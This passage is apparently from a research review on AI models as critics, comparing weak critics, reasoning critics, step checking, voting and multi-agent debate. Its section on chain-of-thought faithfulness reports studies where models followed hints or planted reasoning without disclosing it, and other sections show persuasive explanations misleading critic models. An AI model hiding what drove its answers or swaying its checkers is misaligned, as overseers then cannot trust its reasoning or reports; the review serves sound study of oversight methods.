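These experiments show that better feedback raises the fix rate. They can't measure its effect on the keep rate, because tests identified the failing programs and the models revised only those. Olausson and colleagues also didn't try a critic weaker than the writer.

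*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou et al., 2024) compared 17 models as critics of the same 3,800 or so responses, drawn from 15 datasets. Models that solved more problems were generally better at identifying wrong answers, and weak models' errors were easier to catch. But Phi-2 and Mistral-7B, which solved similar shares of the problems (45% and 47%), scored 26 and 56 as critics on a scale where random guessing scored 51. Some weaker models also judged a stronger model's answers nearly as well as that model did itself, or even better.

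The benchmark also showed an early sign of the problem that Zhang and Shrestha later studied. GPT-4 solved 74.3% of the problems itself, but only 70.0% of the collected responses were right after it had critiqued and corrected them.

#### A weak critic that only comments

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, paired strong writers with much smaller critics. The critic commented on the draft, and the writer produced the final answer. On GPQA Diamond and IFEval (a test of following instructions), the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 wrote and a 3.8-billion-parameter version criticised. On 60 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B wrote and Qwen3-1.7B criticised, both with reasoning on.

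| Test | One draft | One draft, revised after critique | Any of 8 revised answers right | Any of 16 drafts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 86.4% | 83.8% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |
| AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 85.0% | 86.7% |

The AIME critic solved only 40% of the problems on its own, yet the writer's score rose by two problems after its critiques. That gain is small, as is the one on GPQA, but the gain on IFEval is large. The last two columns compare the methods at 16 calls to the writer each, not counting calls to the critic. In this comparison, critique clearly beat extra drafts on IFEval, did slightly better on GPQA and did slightly worse on AIME. Both columns assume that someone can pick out the right answer whenever the writer produces it.

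Bad critiques could make the writer's answers worse. On GPQA, the researchers looked for a critique that had led the writer to change a right answer to a wrong one, and reused it on the writer's other drafts for the same problem. With four attempts per problem, the writer then found a right answer on 68.2% of problems, compared with 74.8% without any critique. With critiques that had led to successful corrections, the figure was 80.3%, but selecting those critiques required the answer key.

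Given the same kind of misleading critique, the writer scored 88.0% on IFEval with 16 attempts, compared with 77.8% without revision. This suggests that much of the gain came from a second look at the instructions rather than from what the critic wrote. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique or with self-critique, so the weak critic's contribution is uncertain.

Even so, these results and the eight pairs in which a weaker critic improved a stronger writer's answers are evidence that the critic doesn't have to be stronger. Weak critics may have done better here than in most of Zhang and Shrestha's pairs because they could only get a strong writer to revise its answer, whereas in those pairs they could replace it with their own. No experiment has yet compared the two arrangements with the same models and questions.

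### Combining critics

Two models that are equally good critics may still find different errors, which matters when someone reads both reviews. Song had models from other developers review the texts and programs that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, which contained planted errors. GPT-5.4, which was given only the text, had an F1 score of 32.1%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. GPT-5.4 did better than Claude on tutorials and worse on code.

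In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two separate Claude reviews found 42.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of a nearly identical set of errors, and the mixed pair's lead over them was not statistically significant. The benefit may therefore have come from adding a better critic rather than a different one. The first run was also among the most favourable, and the mixed pair's result fell to 44.7% in other combinations of runs.

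A critic from another developer also has gaps in its knowledge. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from the other developers' models to such gaps. In most of these, the critic reported that a feature or tool mentioned in the text did not exist.

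## Does a critic judge better by reasoning, or by reading the writer's reasoning?

A critic usually judges mathematics and code more accurately if it reasons before giving a verdict. Reading the writer's chain of thought helps it find where a solution went wrong, but also makes most critics accept more wrong answers. The main exceptions are strong critics reviewing weaker writers.

### Immediate and reasoned verdicts

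The model that compared responses for Constitutional AI chose more accurately when it reasoned step by step first. Reasoning also pushed the probabilities it assigned to the responses close to 0% or 100%, so Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40% and 60% before using them for training.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares critics with their built-in reasoning on and off. On a multilingual test of judging, the average score was 84.5 with reasoning and 75.6 without. The comparison does not show how much more a long check helps than a short one.

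According to *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), reasoning helps critics judge mathematics and code, where they have to check intermediate steps. On factual recall and short questions, critics mostly reach the same verdict with or without it. In some cases, reasoning introduced irrelevant considerations and made the verdict worse. Writers also benefit from reasoning mainly in mathematics and logic.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that critics are also less consistent when they must answer without reasoning first. On hard comparisons, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. Consistency is weaker evidence than accuracy, since a critic can make the same mistake every time.

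Reasoning doesn't stop a critic from being swayed by presentation. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude models and Qwen3 32B weighed sources with reasoning on and off. A plausible-looking description of a source's methods influenced all four models in both modes. The effect was larger with reasoning in three of them, including Qwen3, where it doubled.

### Checking each step

A critic can reason about a solution as a whole or go through it step by step. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) takes the first approach. The critic writes an assessment of the solution that ends with "Yes" or "No". The solution's score is the probability of "Yes", which can be averaged over several assessments.

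In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-70B to explain whether each step of a solution is right and then label the step. If the model finds a wrong step, it rewrites the solution from there. For comparison, they trained a version that gave only the labels. The acceptance rates below follow from their precision and recall figures. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

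| Test | Critic's output | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Labels only | 99% | 77% | 89.5% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning and labels | 95% | 42% | 92.3% |
| MATH500 | Labels only | 91% | 64% | 63.8% |
| MATH500 | Reasoning and labels | 72% | 26% | 72.2% |

The critic with reasoning accepted far fewer wrong answers than the labels-only critic, and somewhat fewer right ones. By the odds rule for verifiers, acceptance by the labels-only critic multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 1.3 on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH500, while acceptance by the critic with reasoning multiplied them by 2.3 and 2.7. Each critic appears to have judged its own solutions, so the two probably saw different answers.

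The better critic did not lead to better revisions on MATH500. With reasoning, revision raised accuracy from 57.6% to 57.8%, a gain of one problem. With labels only, it raised accuracy by 2.2 points. The reasoning critic rejected 28% of the right answers, and each of those rejections started a rewrite that could make the answer wrong. It worked better as a filter, where removing the solutions it rejected from a vote among 512 raised accuracy from 65.4% to 68.4%.

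A successful revision is also weak evidence that the critique was sound. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the task is to find the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The writer works out that the cube n³ must be a multiple of 3, concludes that n must be one too, and then picks n = 6, which gives 216. The critic rejects the claim that n must be a multiple of 3, and the revision reaches the right answer, 27. But the claim is true, because 3 is prime. The writer's mistake was overlooking n = 3 in the next step. Zheng and colleagues present this critique as a success. It would also pass their rule for collecting training data, which accepts any critique that turns a wrong answer into a right one.

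### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a critic can locate errors. People marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one, and the critic has to name that step or report that there is none. Let E be the share of faulty solutions in which it names the right step, and C the share of sound solutions that it passes. The score is their harmonic mean:

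score = 2 × E × C / (E + C).

A critic that passes everything has C = 100% but E = 0, so it scores zero.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the benchmark's 400 solutions to GSM8K problems to compare ways of checking. Each cell gives E, then C, in percent.

| Model | Whole solution at once | Each step in order | Tracing the error back |
|---|---|---|---|
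| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 / 98.4 | 68.1 / 94.8 | 68.1 / 94.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7 / 93.3 | 71.0 / 97.4 | 76.8 / 90.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.6 / 94.3 | 68.6 / 93.3 | 70.5 / 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.7 / 79.3 | 79.7 / 95.3 | 80.7 / 95.3 |

Qwen2.5-32B found many more errors when it went through the steps in order. DeepSeek-V3.2 found about as many either way, but going step by step reduced the share of sound solutions it wrongly faulted from 21% to 5%. The figures for whole solutions come from the benchmark's leaderboard, so differences in set-up may explain part of the change. All four models are older than the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

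A critic that checks steps in order may not see an error until a later step, and the last column addresses this problem. Suppose a shop sells pens at 2 dollars and notebooks at 5, and a customer buys 10 items for 41 dollars. A writer who miscounts the items as 11 sets up the equation 2p + 5(11 − p) = 41 and correctly solves it to get 4⅔ pens. A critic that missed the miscount will probably object to the fraction of a pen, although that step follows from the ones before it. If the writer then changes only that step, the miscount remains.

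Wang and colleagues trace such errors back in four stages:

1. The critic asks whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and whether it supports the next one.
2. Where the two answers disagree, the critic splits the steps into smaller ones and checks again. The earliest fault that remains shows where the error became visible.
3. The critic lists up to five steps where the error may have started, rewrites each one and checks whether the new version fits its neighbours.
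4. The critic uses these results to choose the most likely origin.

Tracing located between 0 and 5.8 percentage points more of the first errors than checking in order. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-72B, came with more false alarms, so its combined score rose only from 82.1 to 83.2. Tracing helped more on an arithmetic task with chains of adjustable depth. On the deepest problems, Llama-3.3-70B scored 56.5% with tracing and 46.6% when checking in order, though on the shallowest it scored slightly lower with tracing, at 98.4% compared with 99.4%. In medical reasoning with planted errors, no method located more than 45% of the errors, and the critic that located the most accepted only a third of the sound solutions.

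A further difficulty is that reasoning models make mistakes in their chains and later correct them. *OPV* (2025) prompts the critic to count a step as correct if the writer properly revises it afterwards. *HSRM* (2026) describes a similar problem for a verifier that reads the writer's internal activations instead of its text. Activations from the final answer predicted correctness better than those from the reasoning, which can reflect a temporary error.

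On difficult open-ended mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) compares how often models wrote correct steps with how often they judged those steps correctly. The second rate was consistently higher, which the paper takes as a sign that verifying tends to be easier than solving. But a critic that approved every step would match the first rate, so the higher second rate means only that the models flagged more wrong steps than right ones.

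A critic's findings also depend on what its prompt tells it to look for. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a prompt aimed at missing premises scored 11 points higher than one that listed several types of error. But false alarms on sound reasoning rose from 20% to 50%, and the critic became worse at detecting contradictions and invented facts.

### Showing the critic the writer's reasoning

A critic can judge a final answer without seeing the writer's steps, but it needs them to locate an error in the reasoning. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed critics the same answers with and without the writer's chain of thought. The critics had to respond without reasoning first, replying "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The table covers 500 factual questions and counts "certain" as acceptance.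 Its percentages are calculated from the published error rates.

| Writer | Critic | Right answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% |
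| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 74% → 98% | 23% → 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 94% → 97% | 17% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% → 78% | 12% → 63% |

The small model's reasoning helped two of the three strong critics catch its errors, but they also became unsure about many of its right answers. The reasoning of DeepSeek-V3.1, the stronger writer, misled every critic. GPT-4o accepted almost as many of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers as its right ones, so its acceptance was hardly any evidence that an answer was right. Tu and colleagues suggest that the stronger writer's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when it is wrong.

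On an easy test, the same effect can look like an improvement. Qwen3-8B answered 94.0% of a sample of GSM8K problems correctly. When it judged those answers, its share of correct verdicts rose from 75.2% without the reasoning to 94.6% with it. But with the reasoning it accepted 99% of the answers, and accepting all of them would have made 94.0% of its verdicts correct. On 140 answers to competition problems, half of them correct, seeing the reasoning lowered Qwen3-14B's share of correct verdicts from 80.0% to 56.4% and GPT-4o's from 95.7% to 90.0%.

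How smoothly the reasoning reads also affects critics' judgments. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the chains of reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original reasoning, 39.2% with the sentences added at the end, and 18.4% with them at the beginning, although the answers were the same each time.

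#### Explanations make critics more lenient

These critics gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and reasoning might have protected them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested this with questions about images. In the main experiment, 14 models judged 96 wrong and 84 right answers. When the models saw the writer's chain of thought as well as the answer, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell from 42.4% to 28.6%, and the share of right answers they rejected fell from 23.3% to 11.7%.

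To separate leniency from the ability to tell right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. If W and R are the shares of wrong and right answers that a critic rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

discrimination = z(W) − z(R), and strictness = ½ × [z(W) + z(R)].

The chain of thought lowered strictness by 0.45 on average, though two critics, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient. Discrimination rose by 0.09, which could easily be chance. Generic text made the critics slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made all 14 much stricter. The leniency therefore seems to come from text that supports the particular answer.

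Six open models then repeated the task, this time reasoning before they gave a verdict. Seeing the writer's chain of thought raised their average rating of wrong answers by 10.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 13.6 points when they judged without reasoning first. But reasoning first also raised their ratings even when they saw only the answer, from an average of 55.5 to 61.9 for wrong answers and from 68.5 to 74.6 for right ones. The gap stayed at about 13 points, so reasoning did not help these critics tell right answers from wrong ones.

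Having critics answer the question themselves before judging worked somewhat better. In a test with explanations written to persuade, it increased rejections of wrong answers by 13% in relative terms, and telling critics to judge conservatively increased them by 25%. The effects varied widely between models. Critics can be misled even when they know the answer. On a set of easy questions, which the 14 critics answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations cut the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

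### What the chain of thought leaves out

Even if the writer's reasoning doesn't sway a critic, the critic can check only what is written down, and an unfaithful chain of thought leaves out something that determined the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts that favoured one option. In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was A. The models often switched to the favoured option and wrote reasoning to support it, without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks.

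In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) kept the question the same but cut the model's chain of thought short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. The answer depended heavily on the chain in some tasks and very little in others.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended the first kind of test to reasoning models. The researchers put a hint about the answer in the prompt and looked at cases where the model used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

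*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a hint. In one of its examples, a model is asked whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model writes that mercury's high viscosity will hold the coin back, and answers no. With a hint attributed to a professor, it writes that mercury has a very low viscosity and will carry the coin along, and answers yes. The hint may have worked by changing the reasoning, in which case the written steps did lead to the answer. But a critic still couldn't tell from the second chain that a hint had reversed the claim about viscosity.

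Newer experiments plant text in the chain of thought itself. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), the planted text gives the model a reason to leave an expected item out of a list. The researchers then ask the model why the item is missing, and another model classifies the explanation as disclosing the planted reason, inventing a different one or evading the question. As the title indicates, the planted reasoning affects the answers, but the models do not disclose this when asked.

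Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, put a misleading claim at the start of image-reading models' chains of thought. Accuracy fell substantially, and many of the remaining correct answers followed a chain that argued for a different option. A critic that judged by the reasoning would have rejected these correct answers. When the researchers instead suppressed the reasoning of five open models, accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points in 23 of 25 comparisons and rose by 5 to 6 points in the other two. For these visual tasks, the written reasoning was often unnecessary for the answer.

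### What to show the critic

If the critic only has to accept or reject a final answer, the safer default is to show it the question and the answer without the writer's reasoning. In mathematics and code, the critic should also reason before giving its verdict. Showing it the writer's reasoning makes more sense when the critic is clearly stronger than the writer, or when someone needs to know which step to repair. A critic judging a proof has to see the steps, because they are the answer.

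A critic could also first record a verdict on the answer alone, then read the chain of thought and look for the first wrong step. Tu and colleagues only compared verdicts made with and without the reasoning, so it is unclear whether a critic would stick to a correct first verdict after reading a persuasive chain of thought.

Whether a critic reasons for itself or reads the writer's reasoning, a test should measure its accuracy on right and wrong answers separately. In the image experiment, explanations lowered the share of correct verdicts by less than 2 percentage points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. The share of wrong answers that the critics caught fell by much more, 12.5 to 13.8 points. Most of that loss did not show in the overall share of correct verdicts because the critics also accepted more right answers.

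## Do several models do better by voting or by discussion?

With the same number of answers, voting usually does at least as well as discussion, and it takes less computation because the models don't have to read one another's work. Both methods help less than the number of models suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Discussion corrects some wrong answers but spreads others, and it often increases agreement without improving accuracy.

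### How many opinions a panel is worth

Suppose N reviewers score the same papers, and each reviewer's error has variance σ². The error correlation ρ is the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. It is 0 if one reviewer's error gives no hint of another's, and 1 if they all make the same error. The error of the average score then has variance

σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

For n reviewers with unrelated errors, the variance would be σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

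n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Eight reviewers with ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6, independent reviewers. Twenty are equivalent to about 3.0, and no number of them can exceed the equivalent of 1/ρ, or about 3.3. If all the reviewers also tend to score too high, averaging does not remove that bias. The formula is exact for averages and a rough guide for majority votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges nine models amount to when they label the same 1,000 items. The average error correlation between two models was 0.391, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the mistakes on those 51 items were wrong choices of "contradiction", which was the right label for only 16.5% of all the items.

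Several answers from one model can be worth even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models to estimate 529 quantities and measured the errors in powers of ten. Two answers from the same model had an error correlation of about 0.91, so 30 answers were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced a typical model's error by only 1.7%. Answers from different models had an error correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 answers equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Combining five similarly accurate models reduced the error by 6.6% compared with combining answers from a single model, but no combination beat the most accurate model. Self-consistency helps much more on maths problems, probably because wrong answers agree less often there.

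### The same wrong answers

If two models get a question wrong but give different wrong answers, a vote among several models may still come out right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On one set of 14,042 four-option questions, pairs among 71 models did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another set, where most questions had ten options, pairs among 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

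Comparing pairs of models with each other is more informative than comparing them with random picking, since some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about 2 to 8 percentage points. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A panel of the best models from several companies may therefore be less varied than it looks.

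### A vote against its best member

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, because the models often make the same mistakes.

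That conclusion is too strong. The vote scored almost ten points above the 15 models' average of 74.6%, and it beat 11 of them. It probably lost to Gemini 3.1 Pro partly because the answers of models that scored below 60% counted equally. Using the best model instead of the vote also requires identifying it first, which takes questions with known answers. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair. Two depended on a document that the models did not receive, and another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

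At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of them (1 − 0.75¹⁵). So although Manrique and colleagues take the 98.4% as a sign that the group as a whole knew the answers, it is no evidence that voting wastes knowledge the group already has.

### Eight models as peer reviewers

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues (2026) compared panels of up to eight models from different families with human peer reviewers on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Individual models' scores agreed with the human reviewers' scores as well as the reviewers' scores agreed with one another. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers' errors.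 The models' combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised.

The range of 2.4 to 3.0 counts human reviewers, whose errors are also somewhat correlated, so it is not the same as the effective number from the formula. But since one model did about as well as one person, correlated errors are the most likely reason eight models did so much worse than eight people would.

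The study uses recorded human judgements as the standard, although these can be wrong. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026), the models also got no credit for concerns that only they had raised. A panel of models could therefore give a human reviewer useful points. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues recommend using such panels to find concerns while keeping a person involved in the scoring.

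### Are the questions simply hard?

Models may fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. In the self-published analysis *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) compared models on 27,842 questions. The median agreement between models, adjusted for chance, was 0.498. After Zinner adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, which is practically zero.

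The adjustment may remove too much. Such methods estimate a question's difficulty from how often models get it wrong, so they count a misconception shared by all the models as difficulty. Difficulty also does not fully explain the peer-review result, because the human reviewers judged the same papers and their errors were less correlated.

For the accuracy of a vote, it makes no difference why the models fail together. Consider again the model that is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% on the other half. Its samples are independent once the question is fixed. Over the whole set, however, two samples tend to fail on the same questions, and the correlation is

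ρ = (variance of the success rates) / (average × (1 − average)) = 0.09 / 0.24 = 0.375.

No number of samples can count as more than 2.7 opinions under the formula. Fortuna and Bertalanič found this pattern in their estimates. When they held the question fixed, the errors in a model's separate answers were uncorrelated, and the only error the answers shared was specific to the question. They could not tell whether this shared error came from similar training text, the questions themselves or a faulty answer key, although removing suspicious entries from the key changed little.

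The remedy depends on the cause. If a question is hard for every current model, adding a model from another company will not help much, but a better model or outside information might.

Even when variety lowers the error correlation, the benefit can be small. Suppose two models check false claims, and each wrongly accepts a share p of them. The share that both accept is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

With p = 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this share from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering p to 15% instead, with ρ still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured a drop in ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. They took the verdicts from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell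 only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different kind of probe, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A second checker's accuracy therefore matters at least as much as how different it is from the first.

### Multi-agent debate

In a vote, the models answer separately. In multi-agent debate, they read one another's answers before they vote. Du and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in 2023:

1. Several model instances, often copies of one model, each answer the question separately.
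2. Each instance receives the others' answers and reasoning, then keeps or revises its own answer.
3. The exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

This differs from debate before a judge, where models argue for opposing answers and someone else decides. Du and colleagues reported that their procedure beat a single answer on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies.

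A fair test of debate compares it with a vote that uses the same amount of compute. Three model instances that each answer in three rounds of debate produce nine answers, and a vote among nine separate answers would probably beat a single answer too. Beating a single answer therefore doesn't show that the discussion helped.

### A vote on the first answers

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a vote among the answers that five instances of a model gave before any discussion. It tested three forms of debate, each at three lengths, on seven benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72% with a single answer, 74% with the best form of debate and 77% with the vote. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. The vote used five answers per question, while a debate in which five instances revise their answers twice produces 15.

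Whether voting or debate did better depended on the task. On commonsense questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.7% accuracy with debate and 83.0% with voting. On arithmetic, accuracy was 99% with voting but only 67% after five rounds of debate in which every instance read all the others' answers.

#### The argument from the urn

Choi and colleagues explain the overall result with a simple mathematical model that treats each instance as an urn containing balls for the possible answers. The instance answers by drawing a ball at random, and for every answer it receives, it adds a ball for that answer.

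Suppose each of five urns starts with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each instance is right 60% of the time. All five instances answer, and each adds a ball to its urn for every answer, including its own. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the average urn now has nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. In a particular debate, every instance moves towards the right answer if four of the five happen to be right, and away from it if only one is. These cases balance out, so the expected accuracy of an instance stays the same in every round. A process with this property is called a martingale.

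In this example, an exchange makes the vote slightly less accurate. The majority of the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one exchange, each instance is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right only 67.5% of the time. All the instances have received the same answers, so their errors have become correlated.

The proof requires that an instance's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the peers whose answers it sees, which is the case when copies of one model all see one another's answers. The urn model also assumes that an instance counts its peers' answers without weighing the arguments for them. If instances could recognise the better argument, their average accuracy would rise with each round. In Choi and colleagues' experiments it stayed roughly flat, as the urn model predicts.

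They then changed the procedure to give right answers more influence. In one version, they used the answer key to freeze an instance's answer as soon as it was right, and after five rounds Qwen2.5-7B scored 83% instead of 71%. A real user has no answer key, so this version has the same flaw as self-correction that stops at the right answer. In a second version, an instance kept its answer if it matched the previous majority, and in a third, it copied that majority 30% of the time. These two versions raised accuracy after two rounds from 73% to 76%, about the same as the plain vote.

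### Debate against nine separate answers

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting, using the same number of answers for each. They tested 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, using 100 problems per test. In each debate, three instances of one model answered in each of three rounds. Each vote used nine separate answers from the same model. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

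| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on every test except arithmetic, where the models had little room to improve. It did worse than voting on CommonSenseQA, and the differences between debate and voting on the other tests could easily be due to chance.

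Voting and debate generated about the same number of tokens. But the debating instances also read one another's answers, so debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens and took 1.6 times as long. With that many tokens, the vote could have used about 30 answers instead of nine.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. The transcript grows with every round, and with some models that reason at length, it reached the system's text limit. The models then returned empty answers, which were counted as wrong. Debate initially scored 1.8 points below a comparable vote, but the gap shrank to less than 0.1 points after the researchers raised the limit and reran the affected debates. Other studies that found debate harmful may have the same problem if they did not check for empty answers.

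### Teams of different models

Ferreira and colleagues' teams of different models provide the best evidence for discussion. When most of a team's members first gave the same wrong answer, discussion overturned that majority 63.7% of the time in these teams and 42.9% of the time in teams of copies of one model. A vote on the first answers would have got all of these questions wrong.

These fix rates for the team's answer don't count the correct majorities that discussion overturned. Other figures suggest that discussion helped overall. Across the debates, 7.6% of instances' answers changed from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. In ten mixed teams, the vote's accuracy rose from 84.6% on the first answers to 87.2% after one exchange, and further rounds did not improve it.

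Discussion among different models improved on their first answers, but using the computation to collect more answers from the same models and vote on them helped slightly more. For 80 teams of three different models, a vote among nine separate answers, three from each model, was right 89.4% of the time, and debate was right 88.4% of the time. The difference was statistically significant, and a second set of questions gave a similar result.

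Debate did beat voting in a few arrangements. Some teams of five instances drawn from four models, with the weakest model used twice, scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU with debate than with a vote. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests, instances with assigned roles such as doctor and psychologist scored 84.2% on medical questions after debate, compared with 82.4% for the vote. But each of these results comes from many comparisons, some of which will favour debate by chance. Giving copies of a model different personas generally lowered accuracy in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, most of all when the personas were nearly the same.

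A team's accuracy depended mainly on how capable its members were. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, and teams of three weak ones 75.6%. But on knowledge questions, some mixed teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by ten points or more after debate, and a vote among the same models gained even more. On the questions about Colombian law, however, the best model beat the vote. Voting across models seems most useful when no member is far ahead of the others.

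### Reconsidering without peers

In a debate, each instance also gets another chance to answer, which might help even if it never saw its peers' answers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of answering again from the effect of seeing peers' answers. Five instances of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. On those questions, each instance answered again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer. It reconsidered alone, saw only its peers' answers, or saw their answers and reasoning. The table gives the results over all 4,900 questions.

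| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after reconsidering alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing peers' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after seeing peers' answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Full discussion was exactly as accurate as reconsidering alone, but used 57% more tokens. With each method, the group correctly answered 107 questions that it got wrong with the other.

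Discussion did make individual instances more accurate. On the questions where they had disagreed, they were right 45.9% of the time after seeing their peers' answers and reasoning, compared with 42.2% after reconsidering alone. This did not improve the group's answer, because a correction matters only when it changes which answer wins the vote. A fourth right answer makes no difference when three of the five are already right, and a second right answer usually isn't enough to win.

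The experiment covered a single exchange among copies of one model, so more rounds or mixed teams might give a different result. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) reached a similar conclusion with teams of ten instances and three rounds of debate. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on hard maths and science questions. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction without peers, and its accuracy was equal or lower. However, they cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, which may have removed the arguments most likely to help.

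### Conformity and persuasion

An instance that adopts a peer's answer may do so because its peers gave that answer, which is conformity, or because their reasons convinced it, which is persuasion. It might also have changed its answer anyway. Hao and colleagues' three conditions help to tell these apart:

- If an instance changes its answer when it reconsiders alone, its peers were not needed for the change.
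- If it keeps its answer when alone but adopts a peer's answer after seeing only the answers, Hao and colleagues count this as conformity.
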